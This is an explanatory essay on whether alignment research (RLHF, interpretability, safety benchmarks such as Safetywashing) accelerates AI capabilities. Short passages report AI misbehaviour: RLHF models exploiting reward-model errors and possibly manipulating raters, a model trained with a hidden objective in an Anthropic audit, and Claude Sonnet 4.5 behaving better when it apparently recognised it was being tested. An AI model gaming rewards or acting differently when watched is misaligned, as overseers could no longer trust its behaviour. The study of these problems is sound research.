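Habryka was wrong that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, because OpenAI had also improved the underlying model. A fairer comparison is between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released before ChatGPT and which both started from the improved model. Commenters citing OpenAI's documentation said that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model.

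Christiano thought ChatGPT was only modestly better than text-davinci-002. A commenter who used OpenAI's models most days agreed, and said the big improvement had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another commenter had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 and was unimpressed, but found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

OpenAI used people's ratings to train both of these models, so the difference between them measures only the effect of the reinforcement learning step, provided OpenAI changed nothing else. A small difference would therefore not show that human feedback matters little. The InstructGPT experiments were more controlled. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 simply to imitate answers that people had written, and their contractors preferred InstructGPT to this version about 73 per cent of the time, so "nearly as well" seems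 too generous to that kind of imitation. They did not test training the model to imitate its own best-rated answers, which is how OpenAI reportedly trained text-davinci-002.

Habryka thought he had better evidence after Microsoft added a chatbot, known as Sydney, to its search engine Bing in February 2023. Users found that Sydney could be hostile and erratic, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed that the next best method did not produce something a company could sell. Another commenter blamed poor training, pointing out that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA were trained without reinforcement learning and did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did.

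A third commenter suggested that the two methods give similar results at their best, and that RLHF mainly prevents very bad answers. That would reconcile much of the evidence, because tests on ordinary questions would show little difference even if a company worried about its reputation saw a large one. But this explanation is unconfirmed, since it relies on Gwern's guess about Sydney's training.

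#### The chat window

Christiano thought people were impressed by ChatGPT mainly because they could talk to it. OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant for the general public and put it on a free website, while earlier models had been offered mostly to developers. Few people had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, so many found out at once. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained the model to imitate good conversations, and that people would have noticed the progress by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

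Habryka doubted that imitation would have been enough. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying controversial things, and he thought RLHF gave OpenAI much finer control over what its chatbot said. Christiano answered that the earlier chatbots had failed mostly because their underlying models were far weaker. Control over the chatbot's output and free public access probably both mattered. A free website would have helped much less if journalists could easily have made the chatbot say something vile, and a polite model that only developers could use would not have become famous.

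#### Who else would have built it

Christiano believed that ChatGPT came from the team of John Schulman, an OpenAI reinforcement learning specialist. He thought Schulman would have turned to language models anyway and done "this or something else equally good". Habryka found the example unconvincing, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the project if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up AI. Christiano doubted this, because Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka also said that Anthropic was the only capabilities-focused company to have set up its own RLHF training, and that its staff came largely from the same group.

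They were partly answering different questions. If Christiano is deciding alone whether to work on RLHF, he should assume Schulman would do it without him. But if a community is deciding whether to have a norm against such work, it can't count on Schulman as a replacement, because the norm might have persuaded him too. Whether RLHF would have happened anyway depends on how many people we assume would have refused to work on it.

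There is some evidence that people outside this circle would have developed the method. Christiano and colleagues cite papers on learning from human ratings and rankings going back to at least 2009. Ziegler and colleagues report that in 2019, at the same time as OpenAI, another group trained a summarisation model against a reward learned from human evaluations. Somebody would probably have tried the method on large language models before long, but Habryka could be right that nobody else would have made it work as a product by 2022.

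#### Dividing the credit

Christiano also objected to how Habryka assigned credit. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the invention of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) all affected spending on AI too. If each of them gets as much credit as Habryka gave RLHF, Christiano said, together they would explain far more than all of the variation in investment.

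Habryka based his $10 billion figure on a guess that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, and could vary by about half from year to year. He attributed half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to the success of particular products. His $10 billion was therefore 8 to 20 per cent of the variation due to products, and ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product in years.

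Christiano had been thinking of a much smaller total. He said he would probably accept that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2 to 5 per cent, and the disagreement shrank considerably. Another commenter thought Habryka's totals were inflated and suggested that the big companies would spend about $50 billion in total. If that was right, another $10 billion would have been a 20 per cent increase, which is harder to believe but would matter more.

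The objection about totals was partly mistaken. A commenter pointed out that counterfactual effects don't have to add up to 100 per cent. If two people found a company that neither could have founded alone, each is counterfactually responsible for the whole company, so their effects add up to 200 per cent. Christiano also noticed a statistical error in his own argument. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical swing of only $100 billion, because many cancel out.

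Credit is therefore a poor guide to what anyone should do. Christiano suggested asking how much spending RLHF had brought forward, and by how long. If companies would have spent the same $10 billion six months later, RLHF gave them six months' use of the money, which is worth much less than a gift of $10 billion. The two men eventually expressed their views as estimates of lost time, but the estimates cover different things.

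| Who made the estimate | What it covers | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, in his footnote | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano, in the comments | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka, in the comments | ChatGPT's effect on investment and the race between companies | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's number is higher mainly because he thought money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most spending on AI, and gave it three to five times the weight. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. He had earlier credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. All these figures rest on intuition, and the two men made the estimates in the comments within months of ChatGPT's release, before anyone could see how long the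 investment boom would last.

### How much alignment it bought

The benefits are as uncertain as the harms. InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer was supposed to use only information in the prompt, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when researchers told it to be respectful, but more when they told it to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was that it usually did what the user asked even when this could cause harm, though they said developers could use the same techniques to make models refuse.

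InstructGPT also learned its raters' preferences. The team had told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspected that this was why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that the result could not be predicted accurately. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time, so even a perfect reward model would have reflected the views of a few dozen people who often disagreed.

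RLHF rewards a model for what people approve of, which is not always what is true or good for them. This weakness is harmless when it leads a model to hedge about pumpkins, but the raters who approved of copied sentences in 2019 showed how it could become serious. Christiano accepts that a model trained this way will probably look for any way to get a high rating, including manipulating its raters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not directly address problems that arise only with AI more capable than people.

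Later training methods have not removed this weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, gives essentially the same objective that OpenAI used in 2019, and the same warning that a model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty for drifting limits how much a model can exploit these errors but does not correct them. If developers set the penalty too high, the model hardly improves.

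Some commenters on Christiano's post thought RLHF makes models less safe than plain text prediction. One argued that a model trained only to predict text stays close to the world its text describes, and that training it to be polite also changes it in ways nobody can foresee. Christiano replied that most of the changes the commenters had in mind also occur when a model learns to imitate good answers, and that he couldn't see what safety property was lost. He rejected the charge that RLHF hides problems people would otherwise solve properly, because he expected that without it developers would hide them with cruder fixes.

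Christiano took one objection more seriously. He conceded that if learning from human judgements can't work for very capable AI, most of the benefits he claimed aren't real. Someone who believes this, as Soares appears to, sees no benefit that could make up for the lost days or weeks. But Christiano thinks people make this argument with far too much confidence, because most of the predicted failures occur when AI is more capable than humans, and nobody knows how much more capable.

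### Nielsen's alignment dilemma

The physicist Michael Nielsen read this exchange and sided mostly with the critics. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He compared ChatGPT to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that people could easily get to do terrible things, and thought that if ChatGPT had behaved the same way, newspapers would still be giving AI little coverage. Well-behaved AI is easier to sell and build on, and attracts more investors and governments. He admired Christiano's honesty but thought he was "only partially facing up" to how much his work would hasten superintelligence.

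Nielsen concluded that most concrete alignment work is capabilities work, and that talk of moving people from one to the other misleads the field and its funders. He did not conclude that everyone should stop, and said he was "genuinely torn". Working on real systems brings the danger closer, but it is also the fastest way to learn, and people who avoid it give up the best chance of learning how to make AI safe.

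The comparison with Tay assumes that without RLHF companies would have had no other way to make a chatbot behave, and Christiano and Habryka were arguing about whether that is true. Nielsen also doesn't estimate how much practical alignment work has sped up AI. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that it does so somewhat, and Christiano's estimate of a few days is consistent with that. To show that the work does more harm than good, Nielsen would need an estimate of the speedup, or a reason to think the work's benefit is close to zero.

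Two years later, Nielsen (2025) offered such a reason in *ASI existential risk*. He argued that controlling superintelligence would not make people safe, because the main danger is the power it gives its users. Others can also remove the safeguards. He cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain a freely available model to be far more helpful to someone making a pandemic virus. In a postscript that June, Nielsen used RLHF as his main example of an alignment method that reduces some risks in the short term while bringing more dangerous systems sooner. He wrote that many people doing alignment work at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made a catastrophe more likely, and that he desperately hoped he was wrong.

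This argument will not persuade somebody who thinks the main danger is an AI that nobody controls, since that person would consider better methods of control worth some lost time. It is stronger against alignment work that companies would pay for anyway. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety", because customers and governments want AI that behaves acceptably, which gives companies good reason to provide it.

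If Nielsen is right about the market, however, one researcher's decision to work on RLHF or refuse has little effect on the pace of AI or on safety, because the company will hire somebody else if they refuse. He would rather such researchers strengthen government institutions and society's defences against dangerous technology, which AI companies have much less reason to fund.

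## Interpretability: a safety tool that may help builders

RLHF made language models more useful as soon as OpenAI applied it, so its critics could point to a product. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network and why it gives the outputs it does, is further from any product. A developer can read every number in a network without knowing what any of them does. Many alignment researchers hope that a better understanding would let them tell whether an AI is deceiving people even when its behaviour looks fine. Some people worry that anyone who understands a network that well can also improve it.

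### A circuit that completes patterns

Much of this dispute concerns one discovery, the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its many attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it.

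Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and the model has to predict the next word. Two heads in different layers do the work:

1. The first head copies into each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" now carries the information that it came after "cat".
2. The second head, working at the final "cat", picks out a token that came after an earlier "cat", which is "sat".
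3. The second head then raises the probability of "sat" as the next word.

Once the model has written "sat", the same steps favour "on", so it can repeat a whole passage. The circuit works even if these words never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by showing models a sequence of random tokens, repeating it, and checking which heads helped to continue it.

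They also made the larger claim that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to predict better by using earlier text in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Across 34 transformers, they found that induction heads form early in training, just when in-context learning improves sharply. When they changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but they acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

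Later work supports part of the claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* describes a 2025 test with made-up sequences. With their induction heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

### Why builders might want this knowledge

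One reader, commenting on *Request*, argued that nobody can cleanly separate the safety uses of interpretability from its other uses. Graphics programmers have detailed tools for inspecting what their software is doing, and the reader thought it "absolutely insane" to build complex neural networks without anything similar. A developer who can see what a model is computing can find a fault directly instead of by trial and error.

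In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described three ways interpretability could raise capabilities. (Mechanistic interpretability means working out the computation a network performs, as with the induction head.) An attempt to make a network easier to understand might also make it better, though they knew of no case where this had happened. Interpretability tools might speed up ordinary development, for example by showing whether a model has learned a particular concept. Finally, a finding might inspire a better design. They gave two examples of this, both recent papers whose authors confirmed that induction heads had been a core motivation.

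Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers they consulted, thought the lack of other examples showed only that interpretability was still very bad. He thought that aligning a language model would require understanding it well enough to write one by hand that was about as good as GPT-2, and that anyone who understood networks that well could probably also make them much more capable. Stephen Casper, another researcher they asked, pointed out that most existing methods for making a network more interpretable make it perform worse. They can both be right, because Casper was describing the methods that existed in 2023, while Bushnaq was describing what alignment would need.

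### The warnings of 2023

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares supported the field and considered it some of the best work that many people could do a little at a time. He guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But if interpretability ever succeeded well enough to affect humanity's chances, he expected that researchers would first come across serious capability improvements and have to start working privately. He suggested sharing such results only within a network of people who had promised not to use them to advance the frontier. He thought stopping the publication of outright capabilities research was much more important.

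A commenter replied that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they picture interpretability as one big theoretical insight. The commenter pictured it as software, which improves when thousands of users report faults and suggest small changes. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further along in five years if everyone could look inside their models by then. Soares, who thinks those months might decide whether anyone survives, would presumably want a lot of evidence that people would use the tools for safety.

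In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (July 2023), Justin Shovelain and Elliot McKernon of the research group Convergence Analysis advised worried researchers to consider other areas of AI safety first, or else safer topics within interpretability. They thought it safer to study an AI's values than its plans, because developers could use knowledge of its plans to improve its planning. They preferred explanations meant for people to those meant for AI, which might use them to improve itself. They also thought detailed studies of a single small model were unlikely to do harm.

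Their main example of harm was weak. They cited Chinchilla, a language model that outperformed its competitors because DeepMind had found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text used to train it. This finding certainly advanced capabilities, but DeepMind reached it by training many models and comparing the results, without needing to know what happened inside them. Calling that interpretability would extend the term to most careful engineering.

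Hobbhahn and Chan were more interested in how widely to share results. Publication lets more people build on the work, including newcomers without connections, and researchers take more care over work they know others will read. But most people who read machine learning papers care more about capabilities than alignment. A few findings probably have most of the effect, so a researcher who has published five harmless papers has little evidence that the sixth will be harmless too. Companies might also train models to pass published tests for deception. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They considered a basic insight into how networks work riskier than the discovery of one more circuit.

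Nanda, who had worked on the induction heads paper, was more concerned with which research people choose. He thought most work that would do direct harm if published was probably not worth doing. He wanted a field that values understanding models more than improving their scores, and he opposed secrecy. In the comments, James Payor said he liked Anthropic's work on transformers but thought Anthropic should not have published it, though he added that not much had happened yet either way.

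Two other commenters tried to turn the disagreement into a bet. One expected that leading engineers, if surveyed, would put some of Chris Olah's publications among the ten best things to read to get better at machine learning. The other offered even odds that none would make the list. The first replied that ten was a high bar and asked for two-to-one odds. They did not run the survey, which would have been an easy way to learn whether interpretability helps engineers in ways that never appear in citations.

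### What Hyena took from induction heads

In the comments on Soares's *Request*, one reader said transparency research had produced "pretty much zero capabilities externalities" and asked for a single example of a substantial advance in state-of-the-art AI that this research had decisively influenced. Another reader gave Hyena as an example, a proposed replacement for attention that might let models handle much longer texts.

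Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation this step needs. One alternative, the state space model, needs less because it keeps a running summary of the text instead. By 2022 such models did well on audio but not on language, and in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated what they were missing.

Fu and colleagues used two simple tests from the literature on in-context learning. In the induction test, a special symbol appears in a string of letters, and when it appears again the model must give the letter that followed it the first time. In the recall test, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". They also measured how well larger models with each design predicted ordinary web text, using perplexity, where lower is better.

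| Design | Induction test, % correct | Recall test, % correct | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3, the new design | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

H3's designers concluded that the older designs could not reliably remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens in different places. H3 has parts for both jobs. One keeps the preceding tokens in memory, another can store a value for the rest of the text, and multiplication steps check whether the current token matches an earlier one. This is close to a version of the two-head circuit that needs less compute, so interpretability research did contribute to H3's design.

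But the tests were an imperfect guide. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both but predicted web text slightly better. Fu and colleagues also reported that H3 with two attention layers beat an ordinary transformer, reaching a perplexity of 19.6. Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, so nearly all of that advantage came from combining attention with state space layers rather than from H3 itself.

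In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) removed attention altogether. Hyena alternates between long convolutions, which mix each token with earlier ones using learned weights, and gates, which multiply the result by values computed from the text. For a text of length *L*, the computation required grows roughly as *L* log *L*, compared with *L*² for attention. Poli and colleagues chose between designs using harder versions of the recall test, with longer sequences and more symbols. They also cited Olsson and colleagues as evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can do.

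On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97 per cent on recall, while the other attention-free designs scored under 3 per cent and the transformers ran out of memory. At 64,000 tokens it ran a hundred times faster than highly optimised attention. On ordinary text, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters roughly matched a transformer of the same size using about a fifth less computing.

That last saving may not carry over to frontier models. It comes entirely from the attention calculation, which makes up a smaller share of the computation as models get wider if their training texts stay the same length. Hyena was also slower than optimised attention on texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens. Poli and colleagues tested no language model above a billion parameters, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's size.

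### Whether leading models adopted it

At Stanford, where much of the work on H3 and Hyena was done, Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang (2023) compared designs of this type with attention in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)*. They found that attention still predicted text better, mostly because the alternatives were worse at recalling things mentioned earlier. H3 and Hyena had passed tests of this ability, but the tests were much simpler than real language. Mixtures did better in later experiments. A network with three-quarters Hyena layers and one-quarter attention trained about twice as efficiently as a pure transformer, which trained about twice as efficiently as pure Hyena.

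*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post of September 2023, said that H3 and Hyena would probably not shorten timelines much, but gave them as a reason to take the risk of publishing more seriously. A reply, evidently by Chan, said that researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but that as far as he knew none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He attributed this to the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat clever structure that people build in. He added that because so few advances of any kind last, each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could matter a great deal.

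Six months later, in *LawrenceC's Shortform*, Chan discussed a stronger candidate. Mamba was a newer state space model that trained about as efficiently as modern transformers and used much less compute to generate text, and its creators also cited induction heads. Chan called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete effects on capabilities. He still gave interpretability little of the credit, because researchers had long studied models on toy tasks and Mamba's creators had not used Olsson and colleagues' own measure of induction.

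Mamba has had more practical success than Hyena. IBM's Granite 4.0 and some of Nvidia's Nemotron models combine Mamba layers with attention. These are not the most capable models. The companies that build the most capable ones mostly keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't rule out that those models use something similar.

Soares's advice probably would not have kept induction heads private. Olsson and colleagues explained how existing models worked and proposed no faster design. They would have had to foresee that specialists in a different kind of network would use their finding to identify what those networks lacked, as happened with H3 only nine months later. Hobbhahn and Chan's distinction fits this case better, because a general account of how transformers learn from context is the kind of basic insight they considered risky. But it is also the kind that alignment researchers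 most want to share.

### Recent uses in building and in auditing

In the more recent *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, argues that studying attention has led to real improvements in models. His examples include outlier values, abnormally large numbers inside a network, and attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little. These examples answer the commenter's request better than Hyena does, because they concern the transformers that companies already use. But improving an existing design is a more modest by-product than replacing it.

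Some researchers openly want to use interpretability to design models. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* describes the company's hope of moving from "powerful-but-unreliable AI to intentionally designed systems". A developer who could do this could make a model safer or more capable, and customers would pay for both. But Goodfire was describing an ambition, which is not evidence that interpretability has improved any frontier model.

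In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the text's length. A developer might use this to choose text lengths early in training. But the result comes from a minimal task and a modified transformer, so it may not apply to a full-sized model.

Interpretability could also make AI easier to sell without making it more capable. Amodei has pointed out that the law requires some decisions to be explainable, and that interpretability could help scientists learn from the patterns AI finds in DNA and proteins. Nielsen's complaint about RLHF would apply here too, since AI that people can use in more places attracts more investment.

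But there is now some evidence that interpretability has safety benefits. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither, failed. Because the successful teams could also search the training data, interpretability explains only part of their success. Later that year, Anthropic researchers used interpretability to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. When they suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour partly depended on detecting that it was being tested. Behavioural tests alone could easily have missed this, although they provided most of the early evidence that models deceive people.

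One critic in the 2023 discussion of H3 complained that defenders of interpretability always mention how rarely it leads to lasting capability gains, even though it had led to just as few gains in alignment. The audits have weakened that complaint, but they don't yet show that interpretability can make a dangerous model safe.

On the public record, interpretability has had a small effect on capabilities. Researchers used induction heads to diagnose and improve a family of designs that need less compute than attention. They would probably have developed these designs anyway, since they already knew that attention was better at language and had older recall tests to work with. Nobody seems to have estimated the effect on timelines, but nothing published suggests that it is close to the weeks of acceleration that Christiano and Habryka attributed to ChatGPT. The public record is least reliable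 about debugging, because a company that uses an interpretability tool to fix a fault in training has little reason to tell its competitors.

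## Attempts to measure safety apart from capability

The disputes over RLHF and interpretability continued partly because nobody had measured how much either had added to capability. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wanted safety researchers to routinely measure a method's effect on capability and publish it alongside its effect on safety. A researcher afraid of shortening timelines could then test for that effect instead of guessing or staying silent.

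### Reporting both effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika start from the premise that intelligence can make a model safer or more dangerous. A smarter model makes fewer careless mistakes but is also more useful to somebody who wants to cause harm. If a method raises a safety score by making the model smarter, its overall effect on safety is therefore unclear.

They prefer methods that make a model safer without changing its general capability, and so have no capabilities externality, to methods that make it both safer and more capable. They recommend that researchers measure how much a method improves a safety score, then how it affects a measure of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard image-recognition test) or scores in Atari games. Together, these measurements show whether the method has improved what they call the safety-capabilities ratio. More cautious researchers can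 look for methods that barely affect capability.

Their worked example is anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike any in the model's training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, but some methods improve detection without making the model more accurate. They also split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (having the right amount of confidence) and honesty. Because accuracy is a capability, they advise safety researchers to work on the other two.

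Hendrycks and Mazeika disagree with researchers who say they have to advance capabilities to study the problems of advanced AI. They argue that many safety problems can be studied already, and that the rest of the field will supply more capable models anyway. But they don't think capabilities are bad in themselves, and they expect humanity to need them eventually.

Christiano objected to the stricter version in an online exchange with one of its defenders. He would rather have ten units of safety progress and one of capability than one unit of safety and none of capability, where a unit of each takes about the same labour to produce. A ratio favours the second project, because one divided by zero is infinite. Christiano would subtract instead, scoring each project as

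safety progress − *X* × acceleration of timelines

where *X* is how much safety progress a unit of acceleration cancels out. The first project scores 10 − *X* and the second scores 1, so the first is better whenever *X* is below 9. This is the right way to compare them, though it brings back the number that nobody knows.

The defender accepted that avoiding all externalities is not the true goal, but thought it was the safer rule because people have strong incentives to make models more capable and are good at finding excuses. If the rule let them weigh harms against benefits, they would soon justify almost anything.

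They also disagreed about what to count as capabilities. Christiano pointed out that honest and reliable models are easier to sell. The defender meant only general skills such as reasoning and planning, and thought the commercial value of safety had a very small effect by comparison. RLHF is a difficult case for this view. InstructGPT at first did worse on some standard tests, and a report based on those tests would have shown no capabilities externality, yet the defender blamed InstructGPT for bringing ChatGPT forward and sending billions of dollars into AGI projects. The defender's list of general capabilities included helpfulness, and a test of that would have revealed the externality, but a researcher who wants to report no externality can choose a different test.

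### Extracting one capability score

Two years later, Hendrycks and others at the Center for AI Safety applied the same idea to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. If they don't, a company can raise its safety scores by training a bigger model and announce the increase as progress on safety.

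They collected the scores of 27 base models, which only predict text, and 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects from school arithmetic to medical exams. They put the scores on a common scale by giving each benchmark a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. This sum, which they called the capabilities score, captured about 71 per cent of the variation among chat models and 78 per cent among base models, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others.

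Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100 per cent if the rankings are identical, −100 per cent if one reverses the other, and near zero if they are mostly unrelated.

Here is an invented example with five models, two capability tests and two safety tests. Rank 5 is the best.

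| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Capabilities score | Capability rank | Truthfulness rank | Jailbreak resistance rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −2.0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −1.0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 1.0 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 1.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The averages are 60 and 40, and both tests have a standard deviation of 14.1. Model A is 20 points below average on each, so its standardised score on both is −1.41. Because there are only two tests and their scores rise together, the first principal component weights them equally, and the capabilities score is the sum of the two standardised scores divided by √2. For Model A, this is (−1.41 − 1.41)/1.41 = −2.0.

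If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The truthfulness and capability rankings differ only for C and D, by one place each, so Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For jailbreak resistance, Σ*d*² = 22 and ρ = −0.1. In this invented case, a buyer who has seen the capability results learns almost nothing more from the truthfulness test, while the jailbreak test measures something else.

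### Which benchmarks follow capability

Ren and colleagues reversed safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them that strongly is hard to tell apart from another capability benchmark. They treated any correlation under 40 per cent as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability, chat models |
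|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Having the right amount of confidence | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
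| Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability and the computing power used in training. It also found that more capable models flattered users more and knew more about dangerous biology, so a developer who improves only general capability makes those problems worse.

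Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would correlate strongly with capability. BBQ, a bias benchmark, asks questions about people from different groups. In half of the benchmark, the text doesn't contain enough information to answer, and a model should say so instead of relying on a stereotype. Scores on this half had a correlation of −37.3 per cent with capability. The other half, where the text contains the answer, mostly tests reading, and its correlation was 76.8 per cent. The benchmark's designers included this second half only for comparison, but Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety result.

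Whether a measure of calibration tracks accuracy can depend on a small choice of formula. A common measure called the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5 per cent, while RMS calibration error correlated at 20.1 per cent. For example, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always says it is 90 per cent sure is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60 per cent of the time and always says it is 60 per cent sure. But the Brier score adds a term equal to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being right, which gives 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model appears to be better calibrated.

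### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation across models doesn't show what a particular technique does. In the invented example, a technique might make model B more truthful without changing its capability scores, and this would be real safety progress even on a test with a correlation of 0.9. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can avoid the confusion by comparing methods on the same model, and that the Brier score may work well for this. They argue that such norms are weak, because others will ignore them once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but anyone deciding whether to publish a method still needs the two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended.

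The results are least convincing for scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors. Ren and colleagues call scalable oversight highly correlated with capability because scores on GPQA and QuALITY are. Oversight researchers use these sets of hard questions to test whether a person who can't answer a question can still get a true answer out of a model that can. More capable models answer more of the questions correctly, but that doesn't show whether a supervisor can tell when a model is wrong.

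A safety property that improves with capability may still matter a great deal. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to leave such properties to future models and work on problems that will persist, which is sensible if the properties will improve enough and in time. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a reason for doubt in an earlier paper. They count "nines of reliability", so a system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine and one that works 99.99 per cent of the time has four. They argue that when the risk is extinction, no level of reliability is high enough to stop improving it. A property could improve steadily with capability and still be several nines short when AI becomes dangerous.

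Christiano has given a better argument for distrusting safety that comes from capability. He worries most about AI that is trying to cause harm, and thinks what matters is how safe AI is at a given level of capability. Today's weaker systems were never going to kill everyone, he argues, so making them smarter sooner gains nothing, even if smarter systems understand better that people don't want to die.

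The numbers are also rough. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 per cent is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to about 70 per cent, and the real uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related. The line between "low" and "high" is therefore much less sharp than it appears in the table.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act by using tools, on up to 22 models. In their first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. In 18 models, the correlation was +0.02, which showed that the smaller sample had been misleading.

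They also found that the link with capability depended on how they scored the same answers. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The benchmark's official score correlated at +0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of safe records labelled correctly correlated at only +0.16. A worse fault of the official score is that a program that always answers "unsafe" would get 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models, even though those models can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

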